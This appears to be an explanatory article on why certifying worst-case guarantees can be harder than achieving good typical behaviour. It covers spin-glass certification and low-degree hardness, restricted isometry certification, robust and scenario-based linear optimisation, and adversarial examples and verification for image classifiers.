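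Montanari's theorem doesn't specify how fast C(ε) grows as ε shrinks. *A Fully Polynomial Approximation Algorithm for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model* (Herman, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) gives a variant of the algorithm that needs only about n²/ε operations, so 1% accuracy takes ten times as many operations as 10%. This count excludes computing the functions from Parisi's theory that guide the algorithm, and n must exceed roughly 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

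Nobody has made similar progress on upper bounds, where the best efficient certificate still gives 2. A sign vector that scores 1.52 is nearly optimal, but this certificate proves only that it reaches at least 76% of the maximum.

### How to hide a solution

Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein argue that this gap cannot be closed. They use quiet planting, which appeared earlier with 3-SAT, to construct matrices that contain a very good sign vector but look like ordinary random ones.

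The obvious way to plant a sign vector x in a random matrix is to add ηxx', which raises the score of x by η. However, *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (Bandeira, Banks and colleagues, 2020) explains that for η between 1 and 2, some other vector combines the planted signal with the noise and scores η + 1/η. With η = 1.9, the largest eigenvalue rises from 2 to about 2.43, so anyone who computes it can detect the planting.

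The quieter method starts with an ordinary random matrix, keeps its eigenvalues exactly as they are, and rotates its eigenvectors. When n = 10,000, about 67 eigenvalues exceed 1.9. Every combination of their eigenvectors with length 1 scores at least 1.9, but before the rotation none of these combinations is close to a sign vector. The planter chooses a random sign vector and rotates the eigenvectors until some combination of the 67 nearly equals it. The planted vector then scores about 1.9 or more.

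The hardness argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose an efficient certifier outputs at most 1.8 on typical random matrices.
2. On a planted matrix it must output about 1.9 or more, because a sign vector with that score exists and the certifier is sound on every matrix.
3. Comparing the output with 1.85 therefore tells planted matrices from ordinary ones.
4. The same comparison would solve a detection problem about random samples. Someone receives 9,933 random vectors in 10,000 dimensions and must decide whether they are pure noise or are all nearly orthogonal to a hidden sign vector. To use the certifier, they take the eigenvalues of a random matrix and assign the top 67 to the directions orthogonal to all the samples and the rest to the directions that the samples span. Pure noise gives an ordinary random matrix, and samples with a hidden vector give a planted one.
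5. The standard efficient test for this problem looks for an unusually small eigenvalue in the samples' covariance matrix. It works only with more samples than dimensions, and here there are fewer. If no other efficient test works either, the certifier in step 1 can't exist.

The first four steps form a proof that works for any bound below 2. The fifth depends on an unproved assumption about what efficient algorithms can do.

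The strength of such a result depends on how quiet the planting is, as shown by graph colouring, where linked nodes in a network must get different colours. A large random network where every node has d links needs about d/(2 log d) colours, but the standard eigenvalue certificate proves only that at least √d/2 are necessary. For d = 10,000, these numbers are roughly 540 and 50. Bandeira, Banks and colleagues report that an ordinary planting gives evidence only against certifying more than √d colours, or 100 in this example, which would not rule out a certificate twice as good as the known one. They closed this gap with a planting whose colour classes line up exactly with eigenvectors, so that it leaves no trace in the extreme eigenvalues.

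### The low-degree method

The evidence for step 5 comes from the low-degree method, which uses polynomials as a stand-in for efficient algorithms. A polynomial of degree D in the data adds up products of at most D entries. For example, counting links in a network takes degree 1 and counting triangles takes degree 3. To measure how well a polynomial separates planted data from pure noise, one divides the difference between its average values on the two by its standard deviation on noise. The degree-D advantage is the largest such ratio for any polynomial of degree D.

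Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that if this advantage stays bounded for degrees slightly above log n, then no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell the planted data from noise, provided the problem meets certain conditions. The conjecture uses degree log n because many efficient algorithms compute the largest eigenvalue of some matrix. They can do this by multiplying the matrix by itself about log n times, which amounts to evaluating a polynomial of about that degree.

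For the samples in step 4, Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein proved unconditionally that the advantage of polynomials stays bounded for every degree that grows more slowly than n/log n. This range far exceeds what the conjecture requires, and it suggests that detection takes nearly exponential time. If a bounded advantage implies hardness for this detection problem, which remains an assumption, then no polynomial-time algorithm can certify any fixed bound below 2.

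The conclusion would also explain a weakness of convex relaxations, a popular family of optimisation methods. A relaxation enlarges the set of allowed solutions until the exact best one is easy to find. The best score over the larger set is never below the true maximum, so every relaxation also certifies an upper bound. If certifying a bound below 2 is hard, no efficient relaxation can be tight here, although Montanari's algorithm gets as close to the maximum as desired without certifying anything.

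### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

Researchers knew from the start that low-degree polynomials can fail where other algorithms succeed. For a system of random linear equations modulo 2 that may have a planted solution, the advantage is zero even for degrees proportional to n, yet Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, quickly decides whether a solution exists. Corrupting a tiny share of the equations makes elimination fail, so Hopkins limited the conjecture to data with added noise. He also required that relabeling the n items leave the planted distribution unchanged and that the entries of the noise distribution be independent.

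Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted a stronger version, in which higher degrees correspond to longer running times. They constructed networks with zero advantage up to degrees not far below n, and an algorithm that recognises them despite noise in time n^(O(log n)). For rectangular tables of data, their construction allows detection in polynomial time. The samples in step 4 form such a table, so the result rules out a general principle that would have covered them, but it does not affect the narrower conjecture about those particular samples. In a third example, the largest eigenvalue reveals what polynomials of degree about n^(1/3) miss, but the entries of the noise distribution are not independent.

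*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the standard version in July 2026. It describes random networks in which any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) links looks exactly like independent coin flips, for any fixed whole number r of at least 3. Polynomial tests up to that degree therefore have zero advantage. But a hidden rule generates the links from polynomials modulo 2 of degree at most r. The product of a few such polynomials also has fairly low degree, and relatively few polynomials of that degree are linearly independent. A test can therefore take part of the network, form products of its entries, and check whether the resulting table has fewer linearly independent columns than chance would give. The shortage remains if the noise is weak enough to leave enough columns untouched. The test runs in time proportional to the size of the network, and Mao extends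 the construction to normally distributed data.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) adds the case of a noisy problem that lacks the required symmetry. A polynomial-time algorithm solves it, although low-degree calculations suggest that it is exponentially hard.

In the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, Wein (2025) suggests that where a fragile algorithm beats the low-degree prediction, the predicted threshold still marks the limit for robust methods, and that this may be the more meaningful limit. But the tests of Buhai and colleagues and of Mao tolerate noise, so in their examples the prediction fails even if it is restricted to robust methods.

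Another response is to prove that a vanishing advantage implies hardness for particular families of problems. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes one such theorem, by Hsieh, Kane and others. It applies to strings of bits whose distribution stays the same under every reordering. If the advantage vanishes at logarithmic degree, no test succeeds once noise is added, however long the test runs. Chen and Li prove a similar statement for patterns hidden in sparse random networks, provided the pattern is close enough to a tree. Neither theorem covers the planted matrices of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem.

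For that problem, the 2019 argument can no longer rely on a general conjecture, but the evidence specific to the problem still stands. The networks of Buhai and colleagues and of Mao hide an error-correcting code, whose rigid algebraic structure their tests use. The planted matrices hide only a random sign vector, and nobody has found comparable structure in them. Mao proposes that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that an efficient algorithm can still detect after noise, but nobody yet knows how to state that condition. Until someone does, the hardness of certifying a bound below 2 is a well-supported guess about one problem rather than a consequence of an accepted general principle.

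### Certifying a measurement matrix

A similar gap appears in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries, on the assumption that most entries are zero. A matrix X describes the measurements, with one row for each of the m measurements and one column for each of the p entries. It has the restricted isometry property with sparsity k and distortion θ if

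1 − θ ≤ ‖Xu‖² ≤ 1 + θ

for every vector u of length 1 with at most k nonzero entries. Measuring then barely changes the length of any sparse signal, and many fast algorithms can recover such signals reliably.

This worst-case guarantee must hold for every choice of k columns. With a million columns and k = 100, there are about 10^442 choices. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that checking whether a given matrix has the property is NP-hard in general.

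Random matrices nearly always have it. For suitably scaled normal entries, Wang, Berthet and Plan (2018), in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, bound the probability of failure by

2 · exp(k · log(9ep/k) − mθ²/256)

where e is 2.718. The first term in the exponent reflects the number of ways to choose the columns, and the second reflects how unlikely any one choice is to fail. Once m exceeds a constant times k log(p/k), for fixed θ, the second term wins and the bound shrinks exponentially with each added row.

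The standard certificate uses only the inner products between pairs of columns. If every column is scaled to length 1 and μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns, the distortion is at most (k − 1)μ. This test is sound and quick to compute, but it needs many more rows. When p is much larger than m, some pair of columns must have an inner product of at least about 1/√m in absolute value, so the test can succeed only if m is at least about k²/θ². With a million columns, k = 100 and θ = 0.5, no matrix with fewer than about 38,000 rows can pass, however small its true distortion.

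For random matrices, the test needs about k² log p rows to succeed. Leaving out constant factors, that is 140,000 rows in the example, while k log(p/k) is about 900. The test needs so many rows because it adds up the absolute values of the inner products, as if they all had the same sign. In a random matrix, their signs vary and they mostly cancel.

Wang and colleagues asked whether a better certifier was possible for random matrices if it had to be sound but could reject up to a third of them. They found that no polynomial-time certifier works on matrices with about k^(1+α) rows, for any α below 1, if it is hard to detect whether a random network contains a group of nodes with unexpectedly many links among them. This assumption is weaker than the better-known planted clique hypothesis, in which every pair of nodes in the hidden group is linked.

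Wang and colleagues point out that scientists often cannot choose their measurements, so the failure bound for randomly drawn matrices doesn't apply to the one they have.

A matrix can be designed together with a proof that it works, as the corrected Pentium table was. For years such designs barely got past k = √m, with the best exponent rising only from 1/2 to 1/2 + 8.15 × 10^-8. *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3−o(1))* (Kümmerle and Mixon, 2026) raised it to 2/3. Its proof ignores the signs of the inner products between columns, and experts had believed that no such proof could pass √m. The proof works because the matrix has a few large inner products, arranged so that no small set of columns contains many of them, and all the others are tiny. The paper also shows that 2/3 is the limit for proofs of this type. The method doesn't help with random matrices, where most inner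 products are around 1/√m in size and a proof that ignores their signs fails once k passes √m.

Adding rows makes a random matrix more likely to have the property, and beyond about k² log p rows the property also becomes easy to prove. Typical behaviour and certification therefore improve together, as in random 3-SAT. This again counts against the rule that guarantees are hardest to get where a system behaves best.

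### Rare bad instances that look ordinary

In both problems, certification is hard because of a kind of instance that almost never occurs. By a standard concentration inequality, the chance that a random matrix with n = 10,000 has a sign vector scoring 1.9 is less than 1 in 10^150. Anyone studying typical behaviour can ignore such matrices, and so can a search algorithm. If no efficient test can recognise planted matrices, Montanari's algorithm must miss the hidden vector and return a score of about 1.53 on them as well, because a higher score would reveal the planting. This doesn't contradict Montanari's theorem, which guarantees success only with high probability.

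By contrast, a certifier must output at least 1.9 on any matrix that contains a sign vector scoring 1.9. If it can't distinguish such a matrix from an ordinary one, it must output at least 1.9 on ordinary matrices too. Similarly, a certifier for restricted isometry must reject a matrix if even one of 10^442 sets of columns is bad. If it can't distinguish such matrices from good ones, it must reject the good ones as well.

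## Robust linear programs: when the worst case is cheap to cover and when it is not

A certifier for random matrices must allow for rare bad instances that it cannot detect. An optimisation problem with slightly wrong data also has a huge number of bad possibilities, but if the problem is linear, a computer can find the worst one directly. Computing a solution with a worst-case guarantee then takes little more computation than computing an ordinary one.

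A linear program asks for values of the variables x_1, ..., x_n that minimise a cost c_1x_1 + ... + c_nx_n and satisfy a list of constraints, each of the form

a_1x_1 + ... + a_nx_n ≤ b

Companies use linear programs to plan production, transport and energy supply, and fast algorithms solve them exactly. But the coefficients are often measurements or forecasts, which the algorithms treat as exact.

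### How small errors break a solution

PILOT4 is a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public collection of problems for testing optimisation software. One of its constraints requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405, with weights such as −15.79081 and −84.644257. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in the textbook *Robust Optimization*, point out that numbers like these usually describe technical processes or forecasts, and that nobody knows them to more than three or four digits.

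The optimal solution satisfies this constraint with equality. One term contributes about 104,958 and the others together about −104,935, which leaves the required 23.4. If each negative term is wrong by 0.1%, the sum can fall by 105, about 4.5 times the required value.

In that worst case, all the errors push toward violating the constraint, but random errors can also cause large violations. Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of independent errors between −0.1% and 0.1%. The solution violated the constraint in half of them, and in 18% it fell short by more than 150% of the required value. A failure rate of one half is expected because an optimal solution usually lies exactly on the boundary of several constraints, where a symmetric error is as likely to push it out as in. *DAOpt* (2025), a study of language models that formulate optimisation problems with uncertain data, still uses PILOT4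 to illustrate the danger. It reports a mean violation of 125%, which is consistent with the coefficients only if the mean covers just the samples that failed.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski examined 90 NETLIB problems to see how common such failures are (*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, 2000). They treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equation or was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, since such numbers probably reflect the problem's structure (*Robust optimization*, 2002). They gave all other coefficients random errors of 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

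NETLIB is not a random sample of the problems that companies solve, so 13 in 90 is not an estimate of how often real plans fail. Some of the fragility also comes from how a problem is written. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) looks at NETLIB problems in which some variables must be zero in every solution. Removing those variables, and the constraints that then became redundant, shrank one problem from 303 variables to 260 and made it less sensitive to errors.

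Ben-Tal and colleagues report that every NETLIB problem has a solution that satisfies all constraints for every error up to 0.1%, with an objective value less than 1% worse than the original. Errors of that size are ten times as large as those that made the original solutions fail in 13 of the problems.

In other problems, protection can worsen the solution more. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 rings that should respond strongly in one range of directions and hardly at all in another. If the ring settings are exact, the best design has an unwanted response of 0.018, against a wanted response of about 1. A design that tolerates any error of 0.1% in the settings has an unwanted response of 0.110, six times as much. But 0.018 can't be achieved in practice. In 100 trials with random errors of 0.1%, the first design's unwanted response was between 97 and 536, while the protected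 design's stayed at 0.110.

### One inequality for all the data

A robust solution must satisfy its constraints for every data value in a stated uncertainty set. The problem of finding the best such solution is called the robust counterpart. For a linear constraint, the requirements for all possible data values reduce to a single constraint, even when there are infinitely many values.

Suppose each coefficient a_j has an estimated value ā_j and an error of at most δ_j in either direction. The uncertainty set is then a box. The term a_jx_j is largest when the error has the same sign as x_j, which adds δ_j|x_j|. Every error can take its worst value at the same time, so the constraint holds for the whole box exactly when

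ā_1x_1 + ... + ā_nx_n + δ_1|x_1| + ... + δ_n|x_n| ≤ b

With 1,000 uncertain coefficients, the box has 2^1000 (about 10^301) corners, and this inequality covers all of them. To remove the absolute values, one adds a variable y_j for each x_j, requires −y_j ≤ x_j ≤ y_j, and replaces |x_j| with y_j. The result is an ordinary linear program with at most twice as many variables. Allen Soyster studied programs of this kind in 1973.

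The box is very cautious if the errors are independent, because they will hardly ever all take their worst values together. An ellipsoid leaves out such combinations. Write the error in a_j as Ω·δ_j·u_j, where the numbers u_1, ..., u_n can be anything whose squares add up to at most 1, and Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these errors can raise the left-hand side by at most Ω times the length of the vector with entries δ_jx_j. The constraint becomes

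ā_1x_1 + ... + ā_nx_n + Ω · √(δ_1²x_1² + ... + δ_n²x_n²) ≤ b

This is no longer linear, but it is convex. *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, shows that it leads to a conic quadratic program, which efficient algorithms can solve.

If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviations δ_j, a solution of this inequality violates the true constraint with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). The same bound holds for independent errors that average zero and never exceed δ_j in absolute value. At Ω = 5.24, this bound is about one in a million. With 10,000 uncertain terms for which δ_j|x_j| = 1, the box requires a safety margin of 10,000 and this ellipsoid a margin of 524. With 16 such terms, the margins are 16 and 21. The ellipsoid requires the smaller margin once there are more than about Ω² such terms, or 27 here.

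### The structure that makes it work

Both derivations use the fact that, for a fixed solution x, the constraint is linear in the errors. Finding the worst errors therefore means maximising a linear function over a convex set, and linear programming duality provides a certificate for the answer.

Suppose the possible errors ζ are those that satisfy a system of inequalities Pζ ≤ p, and that an error ζ raises the left-hand side of the constraint by v'ζ, where v depends on x. Take any list λ of non-negative multipliers with P'λ = v. Then

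v'ζ = λ'Pζ ≤ λ'p

for every possible error, so the multipliers prove that the increase never exceeds λ'p. The duality theorem adds that the best multipliers give exactly the true maximum. The gap between search and certificate in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem therefore doesn't arise here. The multipliers also enter the problem linearly, so a solver can choose the solution and its certificate together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that the robust counterpart remains efficiently solvable for a broad family of convex uncertainty sets, and that its size grows only polynomially.

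This is strong evidence against the rule that guarantees are hardest to get where a system behaves best. A protected NETLIB solution works for typical errors because it works for all errors in the uncertainty set, and proving that takes about as much effort as finding the solution. Having many possible failures doesn't make certification hard when the worst one is easy to find. But the guarantee covers only errors in the set. If the set allows errors of up to 0.1% and the real ones are 0.3%, the certificate is still correct but doesn't apply to them.

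The method breaks down when errors enter a constraint as squares. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski note that for convex quadratic constraints, even a box of possible errors can make the robust counterpart NP-hard. The worst error is still at a corner of the box, but finding that corner now means choosing a sign for every error to maximise a quadratic function, which is the same kind of problem as finding the best sign vector in a spin glass. They offer an efficient approximate test that accepts only robust solutions. Any solution it rejects fails for some error in a box π/2 (about 1.57) times as large. Engineers seldom know the size of their errors that precisely, so they may lose little by using the approximation.

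### A budget for errors

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed an uncertainty set that keeps the program linear and is less cautious than the box. The modeller chooses a budget Γ and protects the constraint against up to Γ coefficients taking their worst values at once. The safety margin is the sum of the Γ largest values of δ_j|x_j|, and duality again turns it into linear inequalities. If the errors in n coefficients are independent and symmetric, the probability of a violation is at most

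exp(−Γ²/(2n))

For example, suppose a lorry must carry 100 crates that each weigh 10 kg, give or take 1 kg.

| Budget Γ | Capacity needed | Probability of overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 kg | about one half |
| 30 | 1,030 kg | at most 1.1% |
| 53 | 1,053 kg | at most one in a million |
| 100 | 1,100 kg | zero |

The budget Γ needed grows only with the square root of the number of crates. With 10,000 crates, Γ = 300 gives the same 1.1% bound, so the lorry needs 0.3% extra capacity instead of 3%.

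A lorry with capacity for 1,030 kg will never be overloaded as long as the total excess is at most 30 kg, which is a worst-case guarantee over the budget set. The 1.1% bound also covers loads outside that set, but only if the errors are independent. If one badly adjusted scale weighed all the crates, they could all be too heavy together. Only the full box protects against an opponent who overloads the lorry by picking 31 heavy crates and making sure the rest are not underweight.

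### Decisions that wait for the data

So far, all decisions come before the true data are known. In many real problems, some can wait. A power company might build capacity now, see next year's demand, and then buy whatever is missing. Let x be the first decision, h the demand, and y(h) the purchases made in response. The company wants to minimise

c'x + the largest value, over all h in the uncertainty set, of the cheapest d'y(h)

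subject to Ax + By(h) ≥ h, with y(h) never negative. Waiting can only lower the cost, but it makes the worst case much harder to find. By duality, the cheapest response to a demand h costs as much as the largest value of (h − Ax)'w over a set of multipliers w. The worst demand therefore maximises an expression in which the unknowns h and w multiply each other, so it isn't linear and the earlier certificate is unavailable. El Housni and Goyal (2017), in *Beyond Worst-case*, cite a result by Uriel Feige and others that it is hard even to approximate the best cost within a factor smaller than the order of log n.

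A common remedy is to consider only affine decision rules, y(h) = Ph + q. Such a rule might buy three units plus half of any demand in the north. The planner chooses P and q in advance. For fixed P and q, every constraint is linear in h, so duality again reduces finding the best affine rule to an ordinary linear program. The resulting rule is guaranteed to meet every demand in the set at no more than the computed cost, but a more flexible response might be much cheaper.

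Bertsimas and Vineet Goyal proved that the best affine rule costs at most about √m times the optimum, where m is the number of demands, and that some instances come close to this ratio. El Housni and Goyal give a simpler example that reaches it. With m = 10,000 locations, demand is one unit at a single location, 0.01 units at every location but one, or a mixture of such cases. A unit bought for one location covers it fully and supplies 0.01 units to each of the others.

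A flexible planner never pays for more than one unit. It buys the unit where the demand is if the demand is in one place, and spreads it evenly over all locations if the demand is spread out. An affine rule has to respond in proportion to demand, so if it buys a substantial part of a unit for a full unit of demand, it must buy a hundredth of that for each of the 9,999 small demands, which is almost 100 times as much in total. El Housni and Goyal's proof shows that every affine rule costs at least 16 units in this example.

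On random instances, by contrast, El Housni and Goyal prove that if the entries of B are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best affine rule is almost always within a factor of about two of the optimum when the problem is large. Their proof uses the set of multipliers w, which depends on B. In a large random matrix, all the row averages are close to 1/2 and no entry exceeds 1, so this set lies between a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) and a copy of that simplex about twice as large. Affine rules are optimal when the set is a simplex, so the loss is at most a factor of about two.

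In experiments, the affine rules did better still. El Housni and Goyal solved 20 random instances of each size, and no affine rule had an objective value more than 4% above the optimum. The theorem does not account for this result, because its formula allows a factor of about 6 for m = n = 30. With 30 demands, computing the optimum took 761 seconds on average, while computing the affine rule took about one second. With 40 or more demands, the computation of the optimum was still unfinished after three hours for most instances. The affine rule may well be nearly optimal for larger problems, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

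The good typical behaviour also depends on the distribution. El Housni and Goyal built a second family of random instances by multiplying the 0.01 entries in the example above by independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Almost every instance in that family has a gap of order √m. Good results on instances with independent, identically distributed entries are therefore weak evidence about a real network, whose coefficients follow from its geography.

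### Why 95% can be harder than 100%

A planner who finds the box too cautious might ask for a solution that satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1 − ε. This is a chance constraint, which Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds introduced in 1958. It is usually harder to handle exactly than a worst-case guarantee, although it sounds less demanding.

Suppose the data can take 100 equally likely values. Finding a solution that works for all of them is still a linear program, with 100 sets of constraints. If the solution only has to work for 95, it can violate the constraints for any five, and there are about 75 million ways to choose those five. Each choice gives a convex set of solutions, but the union of these sets is generally not convex, so a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

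With continuous errors, even checking whether a given solution satisfies a chance constraint is hard outside a few special cases, especially when ε is very small, according to Ben-Tal and colleagues. Sampling can estimate the violation probability, but by the rule of three, a bound of one in a billion requires three billion samples with no violations. One special case is a single linear constraint with normal errors, where the chance constraint is identical to the ellipsoid inequality, with Ω equal to 3.09 for ε = 0.001.

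In linear optimisation, a claim about typical behaviour can be harder to certify than a claim about the worst case. Planners often avoid this difficulty by choosing an uncertainty set, such as an ellipsoid or a budget set, large enough that protecting against every case in it guarantees the chance constraint. The resulting solution may have a worse objective value than necessary.

Ben-Tal and colleagues also question whether probabilities are meaningful in a case like PILOT4, where the true coefficients are fixed but not known exactly. One might be able to describe how measurement errors are distributed around the true values, but a chance constraint requires the distribution of the true values given the measurements. Even when the data are random, learning a general distribution of many variables takes an unrealistic number of observations. They accept that probabilistic guarantees make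 good sense for services with many similar users, such as call centres, because the failure probability translates into a share of dissatisfied customers.

### Replacing the uncertainty set with samples

The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced in the mid-2000s, avoids both the search for the worst case and the exact calculation of probabilities. The designer draws N independent samples of the uncertain data and finds the best solution that satisfies the constraints for all N. If the constraints are convex in the decision variables, this is an ordinary convex program, even when the errors enter in a complicated way. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state the main guarantee. With d decision variables and

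N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)

samples, the solution violates the constraints with probability at most ε for a fresh draw of the data. This holds with confidence 1 − β, where β is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative set of samples.

For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β equal to one in a million, ln(1/β) is 13.8, so N = 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,800 samples. For ε = 0.0001, the factor of 200 becomes 20,000 and N rises to about 476,000. Raising the confidence adds far fewer samples. In the first case, lowering β from one in a million to one in a trillion adds only about 2,800.

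The number of variables matters because the same samples both choose the solution and test it. In a convex program with d variables, at most d constraints determine the optimum, and removing any other constraint leaves it unchanged. Suppose we draw N + 1 samples and set one aside at random. The solution computed from the other N can violate that sample only if the sample's constraint is among those that determine the optimum for all N + 1. The probability of this is at most d/(N + 1), or about 0.2% for 4,800 samples and 10 variables. This limits the average probability of violation over sample draws, whereas the theorem gives a bound that holds with high confidence for a single draw.

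Campi and colleagues also give a sharper condition,

the sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. For the first example it lowers the requirement to about 3,300 samples. With a single decision variable it becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which is the calculation behind the rule of three.

The result bounds the share of possible data for which the solution violates its constraints, but it doesn't identify those data or limit how badly the constraints fail there. The share is also measured under the distribution from which the designer sampled. In one of Campi and colleagues' examples, the designer of a noise-suppressing controller samples two unknown parameters uniformly from a square. The resulting 1% is a share of the square's area, and it equals a real failure rate only if actual systems are spread evenly over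 that square.

No number of samples can reduce the certified share to zero. If one data value in a billion breaks the solution, 476,000 samples would almost certainly miss it, and the designer would compute the same solution as if that value didn't exist. In the formula, N goes to infinity as ε or β goes to zero. For the lorry, by contrast, one inequality covers the load in which all 100 crates are too heavy, which random sampling would practically never produce.

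More recent versions of the theory keep this limit. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a bound that depends on the complexity k of a design, the smallest number of samples that would have led to the same design. With 4,800 samples and β at one in a million, the bound is about 0.35% even when k is zero, meaning the data had no influence on the design.

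Their new result lets a designer reuse the samples to check a property that played no part in the design. For example, an engineer might design a controller to be stable and later ask how often it is stable with a comfortable margin. The engineer counts the samples for which the margin is too small and adds that number to k, the complexity of the original design. If k is 10 and another 20 of the 4,800 samples fail the stricter requirement, the total is 30, and the certified failure probability is about 1.5%. The observed rate is only about 0.4%, or up to 0.6% if the 10 samples behind the design also fail. The certified figure is higher because the guarantee holds for every distribution and needs no fresh test data.

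## Image classifiers: adversarial examples and the cost of verification

When data errors enter a constraint linearly, a computer can find the worst one directly. An image classifier can also receive slightly wrong data, but its output depends on the pixels much less regularly. For most images that an ordinary neural network labels correctly, there is a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but makes the network give a wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

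Whether a network withstands these changes depends on how large they can be, so researchers limit them to a perturbation ball around each image. The most common ball contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Geometrically, it is a box, like the simplest uncertainty set for linear programs. A network is robust on an image if it labels every image in the ball correctly.

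Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as frogs and lorries. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and ε is often 8/255, so each number can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If only whole-number changes are allowed, one ball contains about 10^3780 images.

### Accuracy, attacks and proofs

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, and many defences followed. The best-studied is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and train the network to label them correctly. Even so, *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) judged that the attackers seemed to be winning. The best-defended network of the time correctly classified fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images after very small adversarial changes,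 while ordinary networks correctly classified more than 95% of unaltered images.

Defences have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 defended networks with the best undefended one, which labels 99.50% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The most robust defended network labels 93.6% of them correctly, and 75.28% when AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, searches the ball around each image for an adversarial example. On average, the defended networks are 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

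A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network classifies every point in the ball around the image correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports it for CNN-7, a seven-layer network trained to be easy to verify.

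| Network (CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255) | Correct on unaltered images | Correct, and no adversarial example found | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best undefended (Bunzel) | 99.50% | not reported | not reported |
| Most robust under attack (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.28% | not reported |
| CNN-7 (Ladner and colleagues) | 57.19% | 36.83% | 35.49% |

For CNN-7, the last two columns differ by only 1.34 points, the share of images on which the verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. The verifier settled nearly all the other cases, so the low certified accuracy comes from CNN-7's errors and adversarial examples. Without proofs, the share of images on which the network scoring 75.28% is truly robust could be anywhere from zero to that figure.

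Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, outperform CNN-7 and give the best certified results at this radius, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Certified accuracy is much higher for smaller balls. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives 78.1% as the best figure on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 0.141 in straight-line distance. For comparison, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 covers a distance of 1.74.

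### How rare errors can lie close to every input

A network that classifies nearly every random input correctly can still misclassify another input close to each one. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. A network is given a point in 500 dimensions and must tell whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

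A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its failure probability on the inner sphere is below 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

Next they attacked the network. Starting from a random point, the attack takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. After each step it moves the point back onto the sphere, so it visits only points that the random test could have drawn. On the inner sphere it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

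The shape of high-dimensional spheres explains this. We can call any direction north. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a random point is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, above or below the equator. Almost all of the sphere's surface therefore lies near the equator, whichever direction we choose as north.

Now suppose that a network's errors fill a cap around the north pole that makes up 1% of the surface. Heights are nearly normally distributed, so the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.104. A typical point can reach it by moving about 0.1. Any other arrangement of the same amount of error would be even closer on average, by a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is thus at most about

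Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles this distance, from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that their errors were about as far away as the formula allows. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves similar bounds for any shape of boundary between the classes and extends the argument to images.

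One of the three designs can be checked exactly. Its boundary between the two classes is an ellipsoid, and the network classifies every point correctly if and only if 500 coefficients all lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, a network of this design made no errors in 20 million tests, and its calculated error rate was far below one in a billion. Yet more than 300 of its coefficients were out of range, so it had adversarial examples. When the researchers instead trained on a constant supply of new points, all 500 coefficients ended in range. Checking them proves that the network never errs, much as checking 534 table cells does for the corrected Pentium.

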